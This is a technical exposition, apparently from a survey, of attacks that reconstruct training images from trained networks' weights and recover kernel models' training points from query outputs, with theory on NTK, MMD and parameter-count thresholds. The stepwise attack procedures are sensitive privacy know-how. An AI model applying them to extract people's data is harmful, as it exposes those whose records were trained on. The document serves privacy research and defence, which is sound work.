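The attack relies on a simplification for networks with very wide layers, where training can fit the labels by moving each weight only slightly. Suppose a small change to any one of n weights changes the output by about 1/√n times as much. If training moves every weight by about 1/√n in the direction that brings the output closer to its label, the output changes by about n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1, enough to move it from 0 to a label of 1. With n = 10,000, each weight has to move by only about 0.01.

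Because each weight barely moves, the network's gradients barely change either. The output then stays close to its first-order expansion around the starting weights:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ⟨Δθ, ∇f₀(x)⟩.

Here f₀(x) is the output before training, and ∇f₀(x) is the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters. The expansion is a linear model with weights Δθ and features ∇f₀(x), so it has a kernel:

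k(x, x′) = ⟨∇f₀(x), ∇f₀(x′)⟩.

This is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Two inputs have a large kernel value if the same small changes to the weights move both outputs in the same direction. In an ordinary network, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed formula and stays constant throughout training.

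Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) give a related result for the weights in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. With a small enough step size, gradient descent on the real network stays close to gradient descent on the linear model, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the width n grows. To measure how far the weights move, they trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images. The relative change in the weights fell as 1/√n in the first and last layers and as 1/n in the layers between them.

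### From the change in the weights to an attack

Suppose a developer trains such a network with the squared error ½ Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))². Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of ∇f₀(xᵢ) for every training example, and the size of the multiple depends on the current error yᵢ − f(xᵢ). The errors shrink during training, but the gradients ∇f₀(xᵢ) stay the same, so all the steps add up to

Δθ = Σ αᵢ ∇f₀(xᵢ).

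The multipliers follow from the labels. Once the network fits every label, its output at each training input xⱼ must have changed by yⱼ − f₀(xⱼ). Putting the sum for Δθ into the first-order expansion gives one equation per training example:

Σᵢ αᵢ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) = yⱼ − f₀(xⱼ).

The solution is α = K⁻¹(y − f₀), where K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training images. This is kernel regression without a penalty, applied to the part of the labels that the untrained network doesn't predict.

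The attacker knows neither the images nor the multipliers. They look for candidates z₁, …, z_m and multipliers β₁, …, β_m that minimise

‖Δθ − Σ βⱼ ∇f(zⱼ)‖².

This loss resembles that of Haim and colleagues, but the reasoning behind it doesn't require a homogeneous network, a margin or weights that converge in direction. As in the attack on networks trained with weight decay, the candidates don't need labels. With cross-entropy instead of squared error, α has no closed formula, but Δθ is still a weighted sum of the same gradients if the network is wide enough.

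In an infinitely wide network, the starting and final weights give the same gradients. In a real network the gradients differ a little, and Loo and colleagues got marginally better results with the final weights. Using both sets of gradients, each with its own multipliers, improved the reconstructions further but took about twice as long.

The search starts from random noise, with twice as many candidates as training images, and runs for 80,000 steps. As in the earlier attack, it replaces the ReLU with a smooth function that becomes steadily sharper and is almost a ReLU by the end.

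### Why a perfect fit recovers the training set

The attacker's loss compares two weighted sets of points: the training images with multipliers αᵢ, and the candidates with multipliers βⱼ. For an infinitely wide network, multiplying out the square leaves only kernel values:

Σ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − 2 Σ αᵢβⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + Σ βᵢβⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

Statisticians call the square root of this quantity the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues used it in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012) to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. There, the MMD is the largest difference between the average of a function g over one sample and its average over the other, where g can be any function in a class determined by the kernel. In the reconstruction attack, weighted sums replace the averages, so the MMD is the largest value of Σ αᵢg(xᵢ) − Σ βⱼg(zⱼ) over the same class.

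An MMD of zero means that no permitted function distinguishes the two sets, but the sets may still differ if the class of permitted functions is too small. For single numbers with the kernel k(x, x′) = xx′, the permitted functions are straight lines through the origin. The points 1 and 3, each with multiplier 1, are then indistinguishable from the single point 2 with multiplier 2, because both weighted sums of the points equal 4.

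This cannot happen if the kernel is *strictly positive definite*, meaning that the matrix of kernel values between any distinct points is invertible. Barzilai and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose the training images and candidates are combined into one list of distinct points u₁, …, u_r, and bᵢ is the difference between the two multipliers at uᵢ, with a multiplier counted as zero if the point is missing from that set. If the two weighted sums of kernels are the same function, then Σ bᵢ k(u, uᵢ) = 0 for every input u. Evaluating this at the listed points gives K_U b = 0, where K_U holds the kernel values between all pairs in the list. Since K_U is invertible, every bᵢ is zero, so every training image with a nonzero multiplier is among the candidates.

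Loo and colleagues reach the same conclusion through a more general theory of *universal* kernels. *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures* (2010) connects universality to the ability to distinguish weighted sets, including those with negative weights. The attack needs to distinguish sets with negative weights because multipliers can be negative.

The theorem has several conditions:

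- The network's width tends to infinity, so that the kernel stays fixed.
- The attacker's loss tends to zero.
- No training image has a multiplier of exactly zero.
- All training images and candidates lie on the unit sphere, which means that the squared pixel values of each image add up to 1.

In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every pixel value doubles both the output and the kernel value. An image with multiplier 1 therefore changes the weights in exactly the same way as a copy with half the pixel values and multiplier 2. Restricting the images to a sphere removes this ambiguity because it fixes their length. It also excludes the all-zero image, which *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) uses as a counterexample. In a network without biases, that image's kernel value with every other image is zero, so it has no effect on the weights.

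Even on the sphere, an NTK can fail to be strictly positive definite. *Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation* (2020) constructs a set of points for which this happens with a ReLU network that has one hidden layer and no biases. On the sphere, this network's kernel is ⟨x, x′⟩ plus a function that stays the same when x′ changes to −x′. For example, three training points spaced evenly around a circle, all with the same label, have equal multipliers by symmetry. Their coordinates add up to zero, which cancels the first part of the kernel, and the second part is the same for the three opposite points. At infinite width, an attacker therefore can't tell whether the developer trained on the three points or on their opposites. Jacot and colleagues include biases when they prove that the kernel is positive definite on the sphere. The networks that Loo and colleagues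 attacked also had biases, as well as two hidden layers, so this example does not apply to them.

Real photographs don't all have the same length, and Loo and colleagues did not rescale them, but many reconstructions were still very good. The other conditions are harder to meet. Real networks have finite width, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the search will find candidates with a loss near zero. The finite-width proof by Tansley and colleagues for random-features models also assumes a perfect search.

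### How wide is wide enough?

Loo and colleagues used the two tasks of Haim and colleagues, classifying digits as odd or even and images as animals or vehicles, with training sets of 20 to 500 images. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 to 4,096 neurons each and ordinary starting weights, and each was trained for up to a million steps with a small step size. To score the results, Loo and colleagues paired the closest reconstruction and training image, removed both from the pool, and repeated this until every training image had a partner, so that no reconstruction counted twice.

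Wider networks leaked more images, and small training sets were easier to reconstruct at every width. Reconstruction quality usually dropped sharply after a certain number of images. For a network of width 1,024 trained on 200 digits, the drop came after about 80 images, and this cutoff rose almost steadily with width. At width 4,096, the best reconstructions looked the same as the originals apart from slight noise.

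Barzilai and colleagues report comparable figures for 500 CIFAR10 images. At width 1,024, 23.2% of the training images had a mutual nearest neighbour among the reconstructions, but only 0.4% had one with a DSSIM below 0.3. At width 4,096, these figures rose to 95.2% and 94.4%. An attack that used only a network's final weights reached 2.0% on the stricter measure.

The result at width 1,024 also shows that having more equations than unknown pixel values does not guarantee reconstruction. That network has about 4.2 million parameters, or 2.7 for every pixel value in the training set, yet the attack recovered almost nothing. Wynne explains the benefit of width through the MMD. A finite network's kernel has one feature per parameter, so a wider network gives the attacker more features to match.

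A wider network's kernel also stays closer to its starting value. To test whether this matters, Loo and colleagues repeated the experiments with *linearised* training, in which the developer trains the first-order expansion instead of the network, so the kernel can't change. At the same width, the attack recovered more images, and more accurately, than after ordinary training.

They also measured how much the kernel changed during ordinary training, using

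1 − ⟨K₀, K_f⟩ / (‖K₀‖ ‖K_f‖),

where K₀ and K_f are the kernel matrices before and after training, and the inner product multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The measure is zero if the two matrices are proportional. It reached about 0.03 for digits and 0.09 for CIFAR10, and the average reconstruction error rose strongly with it. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, since width and the number of images affect both quantities. The linearised experiment is more convincing because it changes only the training method.

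A kernel that changes less may also help explain why classifiers with more classes leak more of their training data. With all ten classes, reconstructions improved, while the kernel changed by at most about 0.01 for digits and 0.02 for CIFAR10. This attack doesn't depend on a margin, whereas Buzaglo and colleagues had suggested that classifiers with more classes leak more because more images lie on the margin.

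The attack worked less well on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and on 64 × 64 pixel images. It recovered only some images from a fine-tuned ResNet-18, and their quality was limited.

### Why unusual images are more exposed

An image with a large multiplier accounts for more of Δθ, so the search should find it more easily. An example with two training images shows what makes a multiplier large. Each image has kernel value 1 with itself and 0.9 with the other, and the untrained network outputs zero for both.

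| Labels | Multipliers | Squared length of Δθ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 0.53 and 0.53 | 1.05 |
| +1 and −1 | 10 and −10 | 20 |

When two images have the same label, a change to the weights that raises the output for one also raises it for the other, so a small change is enough. When the labels differ, the network has to separate two images that it initially treats almost alike. Their contributions to the weights mostly cancel, so the multipliers must be 19 times larger.

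A general formula shows what happens with more images. Let ŷ be the prediction for one image by a kernel regression on all the others. Then

α = (y − ŷ)/q,

where q is the part of k(x, x) that the other images can't account for. In the example, q is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The first image, with label +1, predicts 0.9 for the second. If the second image's label is +1, the error is 0.1 and the multiplier is 0.1/0.19 = 0.53. If its label is −1, the error is −1.9 and the multiplier is −10. An image that the rest of the training set predicts perfectly has a multiplier of zero, so the attacker can't recover it. The same is true of a record that lies exactly on a fitted line.

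Loo and colleagues also connect the multiplier to the speed of learning. Up to a factor of the step size η, each αᵢ equals the error yᵢ − f(xᵢ) summed over training. In the two-image example, the errors shrink as exp(−1.9ηt) when the labels agree and exp(−0.1ηt) when they differ, where t is the training time. The pair with different labels therefore takes 19 times as long to learn and has multipliers 19 times as large.

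Real images followed the same pattern. Across eight combinations of task, width and training-set size, the correlation between the size of an image's multiplier and its reconstruction error ranged from −0.44 to −0.75, so the multiplier matters a good deal but isn't the only factor. The people whose privacy is most at risk are those whose records look unusual for their label, and an average score over the training set can hide this.

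### Stopping training early

Developers often stop training before the network fits its data perfectly, because this can improve accuracy on new inputs. It doesn't block the attack. After training time t, the change in the weights is still a weighted sum of the same gradients, with multipliers

α(t) = K⁻¹(I − exp(−ηKt))(y − f₀).

The proof of recovery doesn't depend on the final values of the multipliers, so it also covers a network that has barely been trained. However, the attacker may not be able to recover the labels. Multiplying the recovered α by K gives how much the outputs have changed so far, and early in training the outputs can still be far from the labels.

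Loo and colleagues attacked networks that they had stopped training at different losses. At the highest loss, 0.1, a typical output was still about 0.45 away from its label of +1 or −1. Reconstructions were generally better when training stopped earlier. Haim and colleagues had found the opposite for their attack, which depends on the weights settling in a direction.

Loo and colleagues find two explanations plausible: the kernel has less time to change, and the images contribute more equally, so those with large multipliers are less likely to obscure the rest. The second effect can be strong. In the two-image example at ηt = 1, the multipliers are about 0.45 if the labels agree and 0.95 in magnitude if they differ, a ratio of about 2, compared with 19 at the end of training.

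If training stops after a single step, Δθ is the gradient of the loss multiplied by −η, so reconstructing images from it is the same problem as gradient inversion.

### Removing the exposed images exposes others

A developer might respond by finding the most exposed images, deleting them and training again. Loo and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10, starting with 900 images. In each round they trained a network on the remaining images, attacked it, and removed the 20 images that the attack had reconstructed best.

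New images became easy to reconstruct after each round. Earlier research on membership inference had found the same pattern and named it the "privacy onion", because removing one exposed layer reveals another. The formula for the multipliers suggests why this happens. Each image's multiplier depends on how well the *other* images predict its label, so deleting a few images changes the multipliers of those that remain.

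The networks also became narrower in each round, from 1,650 neurons per layer for 900 images to 245 for the last 20. Loo and colleagues see this as further evidence for the onion effect, since the attack kept improving as the networks shrank. But the training set shrank faster than the networks, so the number of parameters per image rose from about 8,700 to about 41,000. This would make reconstruction easier even without an onion effect.

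Deleting exposed images reduced test accuracy less than deleting random ones, as long as the classes stayed balanced. Without that restriction, the classes eventually became so uneven that accuracy was poor. The advantage over random deletion also disappeared when the networks underfitted their data. Deleting exposed images may therefore be a reasonable way to shrink a dataset, but it doesn't protect the people whose images remain.

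### Fewer candidates than training images

The attack normally uses more candidates than there are training images. Loo and colleagues also tried using only 20 candidates for a network trained on 500 CIFAR10 images. All but a few of the results looked more like averages of a class than training images, but a new network trained on these 20 images was almost as accurate as one trained on all 500.

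This is *dataset distillation*, which replaces a dataset with a few synthetic examples that train a model about equally well. A standard method, kernel inducing points (KIP), comes from *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression*. Let T be the full training set and R the small synthetic one. KIP adjusts R to minimise

‖y_T − K_TR K_RR⁻¹ y_R‖²,

where K_TR holds the kernel values between the two sets and K_RR those within the synthetic set. The expression K_TR K_RR⁻¹ y_R is what a kernel regression trained only on R predicts for the full training set, so KIP looks for synthetic images that lead to the right predictions.

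Loo and colleagues proved that the reconstruction loss has nearly the same form. For an infinitely wide network, and taking the untrained outputs as zero, the multipliers are α_T = K_TT⁻¹y_T for the training images and α_R = K_RR⁻¹y_R for the candidates. Substituting these into the MMD and rearranging gives

eᵀ K_TT⁻¹ e + α_Rᵀ (K_RR − K_RT K_TT⁻¹ K_TR) α_R,

where e = y_T − K_TR K_RR⁻¹ y_R is the list of KIP's prediction errors. The first term penalises these errors but weights them by K_TT⁻¹, so treating two similar images differently costs more than making the same mistake on both. The second term is never negative. It measures how much of the candidates' features the training images can't account for, and it is zero when every candidate is a training image.

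The two-image example shows when one image can stand in for two. Suppose the attacker has only one candidate, which matches the first image exactly and has multiplier 1. If the labels agree, the loss is 0.05, compared with a squared length of 1.05 for Δθ, so a single image explains 95% of the change in the weights. If the labels differ, the loss is 19 out of 20, and the attacker also needs the second image. A summary of a class can therefore replace its typical images, but unusual images are harder to replace.

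Loo and colleagues turned their loss into a distillation method, RKIP. It computes the kernel from the real training images, so it is a tool for the developer. An attacker can use only RKIP-finite, which runs the reconstruction attack on a trained network's weights with fewer candidate images than training images. The table shows test accuracy after reducing 500 images to 20 and training on those 20. The finite networks had a width of 4,096.

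| Training data | Digits, finite network | Digits, infinite width | CIFAR10, finite network | CIFAR10, infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 images | 92.9% | 93.2% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| 20 from KIP | 57.4% | 91.5% | 35.3% | 71.0% |
| 20 from RKIP | 89.6% | 91.4% | 72.2% | 74.7% |
| 20 from RKIP-finite | 88.5% | 87.3% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| 20 random training images | 73.5% | 74.1% | 70.4% | 70.8% |

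KIP and RKIP did about equally well on digits at infinite width, but KIP's images were of little use for training a finite network. Loo and colleagues suggest that RKIP's images work better there because the second term in their loss keeps the images close to the training data, but they did not test this separately. The original KIP work reports much better transfer, with a finite network reaching 86.5% accuracy on all ten digits after training on only ten synthetic images, so the failure in the table may depend on the set-up.

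The advantage over random images is clear for digits, but for finite networks on CIFAR10 it is only about two percentage points, less than the variation between repeated runs.

An attacker using RKIP-finite may recover no actual training image but still get a small dataset that trains a nearly equivalent digit classifier, with 88.5% accuracy compared with 92.9%. Publishing distilled images may also compromise privacy, since RKIP occasionally reproduced a training image.

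## How many parameters must a model have for its data to be recoverable?

Loo and colleagues proved that an attacker can recover a whole training set from an infinitely wide network, but real networks have finite width. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a finite model needs roughly p = nd parameters before all n training examples of d numbers each can be recovered, or one parameter for each number in the training set. Haim and colleagues had used the same count as a rule of thumb. Iurada and colleagues proved part of it for the random-features model, a simple type of network.

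### A network whose first layer never changes

A random-features model has two layers. The first uses a fixed random matrix V to turn an input x into p features, φ(x) = σ(Vx), where σ is the activation function. Training changes only the p weights θ of the second layer, which outputs ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩.

Because the features stay fixed, the model is a kernel method, and training it from zero on the squared error gives the usual weighted sum:

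θ = Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ), with α = K⁻¹y,

where K is again the kernel matrix of the training examples. For ordinary networks, the corresponding equation is exact only at infinite width. Here it holds at any width large enough to fit the labels.

When p is larger than n, many choices of θ fit the labels, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the shortest one, called the *minimum-norm solution*. For a single training example with features (3, 4) and label 5, the weights (5/3, 0) fit the label, but gradient descent gives (0.6, 0.8), which is shorter and points in the same direction as the features.

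Researchers can also vary the number of parameters p in this model without changing the data, unlike in ordinary linear regression, which has one weight per input entry.

### Fitting labels takes far fewer parameters

Fitting n labels means solving n equations, so p = n parameters are usually enough. An attacker has p equations, one per trained weight. If all images have the same known length, the attacker has nd unknowns, because each image has d − 1 unknown pixel values and one unknown multiplier.

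Iurada and colleagues trained random-features models of different sizes to tell 50 CIFAR10 images of frogs from 50 of trucks. With n = 100 images of d = 3,072 values each, nd is 307,200. The training error fell to almost zero once the number of parameters, p, passed 100, but the reconstruction error fell only when p was on the order of 307,200. Both thresholds are order-of-magnitude estimates. With about 3.1 million parameters, ten times nd, the attack recovered all 100 images, and they looked very similar to the originals.

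Iurada and colleagues suspect that nobody can recover the whole dataset when p is far below nd, because p numbers of fixed precision can't store nd numbers of the same precision. They haven't proved this, and the argument assumes that pixels are independent, whereas the pixels of a photograph are correlated. It also doesn't rule out recovering single images. A model well below the threshold may still reveal a few outliers, and image generators reproduce some training images despite having far fewer parameters than their training sets have pixel values.

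### What is proved above the threshold

Suppose an attacker finds n candidates, and the *span* of their features (the set of all weighted sums of those features) contains the features of every training example. If p is much larger than nd, then by the main theorem, with high probability every candidate is close to a training example.

The proof first shows that the candidates and the training examples must have the same span, so each candidate z satisfies φ(z) = Σ aᵢφ(xᵢ) for some numbers aᵢ. The rest of the proof rules out candidates that blend several training images.

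For example, suppose the activation function has a linear part and a cubic part. Let cᵢ be the cosine similarity between z and xᵢ, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The equation for φ(z) requires each aᵢ to be close to cᵢ³ and the squares of the aᵢ to add up to about 1. An even blend of two perpendicular training images has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so each aᵢ would be about 0.35. Their squares add up to only 0.25, so the blend does not satisfy the equation. With a linear activation, aᵢ would equal cᵢ, the squares would add up to 1, and the blend would satisfy it.

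The errors in "close" and "about" scale as √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires p to be much larger than nd because these errors must be small for every possible candidate at once.

The theorem also requires that the inputs all have length √d and come from a distribution without heavy tails, that n grow at most in proportion to d, and that p grow faster than nd(log d)². For the 100 CIFAR10 images, nd(log d)² is about 20 million, so the experiments succeeded with fewer parameters than the theorem requires.

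The activation function must also be smooth, with a nonlinear part that is neither purely even nor purely odd. Otherwise the attacker may be unable to tell an image from its negative. ReLU breaks this condition because it equals h/2 + |h|/2, and its nonlinear part, |h|/2, is the same for h and −h. In one experiment with ReLU, some reconstructions came out as negatives. When Iurada and colleagues added tanh to the ReLU and repeated the run, the negatives disappeared. Their error scores for ReLU models ignore the sign of each image, which seems fair because a negative still shows what was in the photograph.

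The theorem leaves open the possibility that several candidates could be close to the same training example, leaving other examples unrecovered. Iurada and colleagues ruled this out only for n = 2. They expect the same to hold for larger training sets, but the number of cases in their proof grows too quickly.

### Searching with a single weighted sum

The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the whole span of the training features. A trained model reveals only θ, which is one weighted sum from that span. The attack therefore looks for candidates whose span contains θ:

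1. Start with n candidates made of random noise.
2. Find the multipliers that bring the weighted sum of the candidates' features as close as possible to θ. This takes n linear equations.
3. Move the candidates to shrink the part of θ that remains unexplained, then rescale each one to length √d.
4. Repeat until the squared length of the remainder is below 10⁻⁷ of that of θ.

The second step is a *projection* of θ onto the span. This attack computes the best multipliers at every iteration, whereas the attacks of Haim et al. and Loo et al. adjust them gradually along with the candidates.

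θ can lie in the candidates' span even when the training features don't. After each search, Iurada and colleagues checked whether the training features were in the span. For models with more than n but fewer than about nd parameters, the search fit θ perfectly but returned the wrong images. Above the nd threshold, the training features fell almost entirely within the span, and the images were correct. Nobody has yet proved that every perfect fit above the threshold gives the training set, or that gradient descent will find one.

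The attacker doesn't need to know n, the number of training images. With 60 candidates for 50 training images, the search returned all 50 images and ten duplicates. With fewer than 50 candidates, it often returned mixtures of images. An attacker can therefore add candidates until the first duplicate appears.

Other changes to the set-up had these effects:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| 20 larger images (64 × 64 pixels) | Recovered at 10nd, about 2.5 million parameters |
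| Logistic loss instead of squared error | Threshold still near nd |
| Weight decay | Little effect, even when strong |
| Pruning (deleting trained weights) | More parameters needed |

In ordinary networks, weight decay can help the attacker by removing random starting weights, but here the trained weights start from zero.

### Networks with trained features

For ordinary networks, Iurada and colleagues apply the same search to the last layer. They treat the previous layer's outputs as the features and replace θ with the change in the last layer's weights during training. The attacker needs the final weights of every layer but only the last layer's starting weights. The equation holds only approximately, because the features change as the earlier layers train.

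| Network | CIFAR10 images | nd | Result as the last layer grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, ten outputs | 10 | 30,720 | Error starts to fall above nd |
| Two layers, ten outputs | 100 | 307,200 | All images recovered at 4nd |
| ResNet | 10 | 30,720 | Error falls after nd |
| Vision transformer | 5 | 15,360 | All images recovered at 4nd |

These networks are unusual. With ten outputs, a last layer of 4nd weights for 100 images requires about 123,000 hidden neurons. The ResNets had no batch normalisation or max pooling, which are both standard, and their first filters were 28 × 28 pixels. The results show that the threshold isn't peculiar to random features, but not that an ordinary ResNet would reveal its training set.

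A small last layer doesn't protect the data either. The last layer of the CIFAR10 network that Haim and colleagues attacked had only 1,000 weights, but their attack also used the other layers.

A model may need as many parameters to be robust as it needs for its data to be reconstructed. Iurada and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a model needs on the order of nd parameters to fit its labels *smoothly*, so that small changes to an input don't cause large changes in the output.

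### A guarantee from the weights alone

In 2026, Tansley and colleagues proved a different result for an attacker who knows the trained weights but not the span. They start from Loo and colleagues' loss, which compares the change in the weights with a weighted sum of the candidates' gradients. The other attacks have the same form. Iurada and colleagues use only the last layer, where the gradient is the list of features. Setting the starting weights to zero gives the main term in Haim and colleagues' attack.

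The theorem covers random-features models with a bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU. It makes three main assumptions:

- The training points are at least a distance Δ apart.
- Every multiplier has a magnitude of at least c.
- The attacker's loss is exactly zero.

If the model is wide enough, with high probability every training point has a candidate within distance Δ. This holds for any number of training points, unlike the no-duplicates result of Iurada and colleagues.

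The proof compares the finite model's kernel with its infinite-width limit. If the two differ by at most a small ε for all pairs of inputs, a perfect fit at finite width is nearly a perfect fit at infinite width. The weighted sums of any suitable test function over the training points and over the candidates must then be nearly equal. One such function equals 1 at a chosen training point and falls to 0 at distance Δ. Its weighted sum over the training points is that point's multiplier, which is at least c in magnitude. If no candidate were within Δ of the point, the sum over the candidates would be zero, and the two sums would differ by at least c. But they can differ by at most ¾c, so some candidate must lie within Δ.

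The required width is enormous. When the activation function is bounded by 1, it is

p ≥ 8(2d + 1)/ε² × (a logarithmic factor).

Even in the favourable case where all the multipliers have the same magnitude, ε can be no larger than about 1/(16n²), so the bound grows at least as fast as dn⁴. For 100 images with 3,072 pixel values each and a 99% chance of success, the bound is about 3 × 10¹⁶ parameters. Iurada and colleagues needed about 3 million in their experiment, ten billion times fewer. The theorem therefore proves that a finite width is enough, but it does not give a useful estimate of how wide a model must be to be vulnerable.

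### When the data fill only part of the space

Tansley and colleagues also showed that the required width depends on the dimension of the subspace containing the training inputs. If that dimension is r, each training input is a weighted sum of the same r inputs. An attacker who knows the subspace has to find r numbers per input instead of d, and r replaces d in the width bound.

For 100 CIFAR10 images, the counts are:

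| What the attacker knows | Unknowns | Rough number of parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| No subspace | 100 × 3,072 | 307,200 |
| A subspace of dimension 100 | 100 × 100 | 10,000 |

The images don't have to be similar for this to apply, because any 100 images lie in a subspace of at most 100 dimensions. The hard part is finding this subspace, which the first layer of an ordinary network can reveal. Training adds scaled copies of the images to that layer's weights, so without weight decay the total change in each neuron's weights is a weighted sum of the images.

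The attacker puts these changes into a matrix, with one row per neuron, and computes its singular value decomposition, which lists the directions in which the rows vary, from strongest to weakest. The strongest directions estimate the subspace, and a sharp drop in strength after the r-th direction shows that its dimension is r. The attacker then searches only within the subspace, and can use the last layer alone. The method doesn't work on a random-features model, because its first layer never changes, so the theorem must assume that the attacker already knows the subspace.

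The smaller requirement for the last layer doesn't contradict the nd law, because the first layer supplies the rest of the information. Specifying a 100-dimensional subspace of a 3,072-dimensional space takes 100 × 2,972 = 297,200 numbers. Adding the 10,000 unknowns within the subspace gives nd = 307,200 again.

Tansley and colleagues tested the method on 100 synthetic points in a 30-dimensional subspace of a 60-dimensional space. Using only the last layer, it did as well as a search given the true subspace, and it needed about half the network width that a search through the full space needed. This matches the number of coordinates to recover, which is nr = 3,000 in the subspace and nd = 6,000 in the full space.

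They also attacked ReLU networks with two, three and five layers, trained on 10 or 100 CIFAR10 images. Reconstruction still worked reasonably well with five layers. Using the weights of every layer seemed to help at moderate widths, but in wider networks, using only the last layer gave lower errors and was considerably faster. On two-layer networks trained on ten images, a full-space search that used both layers did about as well as the subspace search.

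The saving is largest for small training sets. The 50,000 training images in CIFAR10 can span all 3,072 dimensions, which leaves no smaller subspace to exploit, and nd is about 154 million.

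## Can a kernel method's training data be recovered by querying it?

An attacker can read the weights of a random-features model because there are finitely many of them. A kernel method with a Gaussian kernel has infinitely many weights, so software stores the training points instead. In scikit-learn's *KernelRidge*, a standard implementation of kernel regression, a fitted model contains its whole training set, "which is also required for prediction", so anyone who gets the model file has the data.

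In 2025, Barzilai and colleagues tested whether keeping the file on a server and releasing only the model's outputs protects the training data. With two common kernels, they recovered most of a training set of 500 photographs from the outputs alone.

### How three kernel methods set their multipliers

All three of the methods they studied learn a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training points, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). They differ in how they choose the multipliers αᵢ:

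- *Kernel regression* minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the length of the weights.
- A *support vector machine* (SVM) replaces the squared error with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf(x)). This loss is zero once the output has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1.
- *Kernel density estimation* uses no labels. It places the same bump on every training point and averages the bumps.

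The table shows the multipliers for three training points on a line, with the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2). The regression has no penalty, and the SVM must give every point a margin of at least 1.

| Training point | Label | Kernel regression | SVM | Density estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 1.43 | 1.16 | 0.33 |
| −0.3 | +1 | −0.28 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −1 | −1.17 | −1.16 | 0.33 |

The points 0 and 2 alone produce an output of 1.02 at −0.3. That is slightly too high for the regression, so it gives the point at −0.3 a small negative multiplier. The same output is high enough for the SVM, so the point gets a multiplier of zero and no attacker can locate it from the SVM's outputs. Density estimation gives every point the same multiplier, so every point affects its outputs.

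A classifier with ten classes usually has ten outputs. They all use the same training points, but each output has its own multiplier for each point, so a point stays hidden only if its multiplier is zero for every output.

### Solving for a single training point

With one training point, the attack takes two queries and a logarithm. Suppose the attacker knows that the model has the form

f(z) = α exp(−(z − x)²/2)

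but doesn't know the training point x or its multiplier α. The true values are x = 2 and α = 3. The attacker submits z = 0 and receives 0.406, then submits z = 1 and receives 1.820.

The first answer alone fits every possible x, because the attacker can always choose an α to match. Dividing the two answers removes α:

log(f(1)/f(0)) = (x² − (1 − x)²)/2 = x − 0.5.

The logarithm of 1.820/0.406 is 1.5, so x = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Putting this back into the first answer gives α = 0.406 · e² = 3.

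With many training points, every answer mixes contributions from all of them, and no such formula exists. The attacker has to search.

### The attack step by step

The attacker builds a second kernel model and adjusts it until it gives the same answers as the first. In ordinary training, the centres of the bumps are known and only the multipliers change. Here the centres change too:

1. Collect m inputs z₁, …, z_m. They need no labels.
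2. Submit each one to the target model and record all its outputs.
3. Create n candidates x̂₁, …, x̂ₙ from random noise and give each a small random multiplier for every output.
4. Adjust the candidates and multipliers by gradient descent to shrink the squared differences between the recorded answers and Σ α̂ᵢ k(z_j, x̂ᵢ), added up over all queries and outputs.
5. Read off the candidates. If the search has succeeded, they are the training points.

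The attacker can choose all the queries in advance, and the work in step 4 depends on the number of queries and candidates, not the target's number of weights. The attack can therefore be run even on a target with infinitely many weights.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) reconstructed training data from a Gaussian kernel model on a small scale, although Barzilai and colleagues later described themselves as the first to do this for kernels with infinitely many features. The target was a kernel logistic regression model that recognised 64-pixel handwritten digits, using 20 training digits as centres. The attack had 1,490 unknowns: 1,280 pixel values, 200 multipliers and ten intercepts. Each query returned ten class probabilities, so 5,000 queries gave 50,000 equations. The five best matches clearly revealed individual training digits.

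A second model in the 2016 experiments used all 1,257 training digits as centres, but the attacker searched for only ten. The results looked like the average digit of each class. Loo and colleagues later got similar class summaries from neural networks when they used too few candidates.

### When do the answers fit only one training set?

Barzilai and colleagues proved that enough random queries determine the training set. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

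- The kernel is strictly positive definite, so that the kernel matrix of any distinct points is invertible.
- The kernel is *almost analytic*. A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series. "Almost" allows exceptions at isolated points.
- The training points are distinct, and each has a nonzero multiplier for at least one output.
- The attacker uses at least as many candidates as there are training points.
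- The attacker draws more than n(d + 2) queries at random from a distribution with a density, where n is the number of candidates and d the number of values per input.
- The search reduces the loss all the way to its minimum, which is zero.

Then, with probability 1, every training point is among the candidates and has the correct multipliers. Each extra candidate either has a multiplier of zero or duplicates another candidate.

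The proof first shows that a model which matches the target on all the queries must match it everywhere. Consider all the wrong models the attacker could end up with. Each has n(d + 1) adjustable numbers, because every candidate has d values and a multiplier. A list of m queries contains another md numbers. Requiring the wrong model and the target to agree on one query removes one degree of freedom, so the combinations that agree on all m queries have dimension

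n(d + 1) + md − m.

If m is larger than n(d + 1), this is smaller than md, the dimension of the space of all query lists. The lists that would let a wrong model pass therefore take up no volume in that space, just as a curve takes up no area on a sheet of paper, and drawing the queries at random produces such a list with probability zero.

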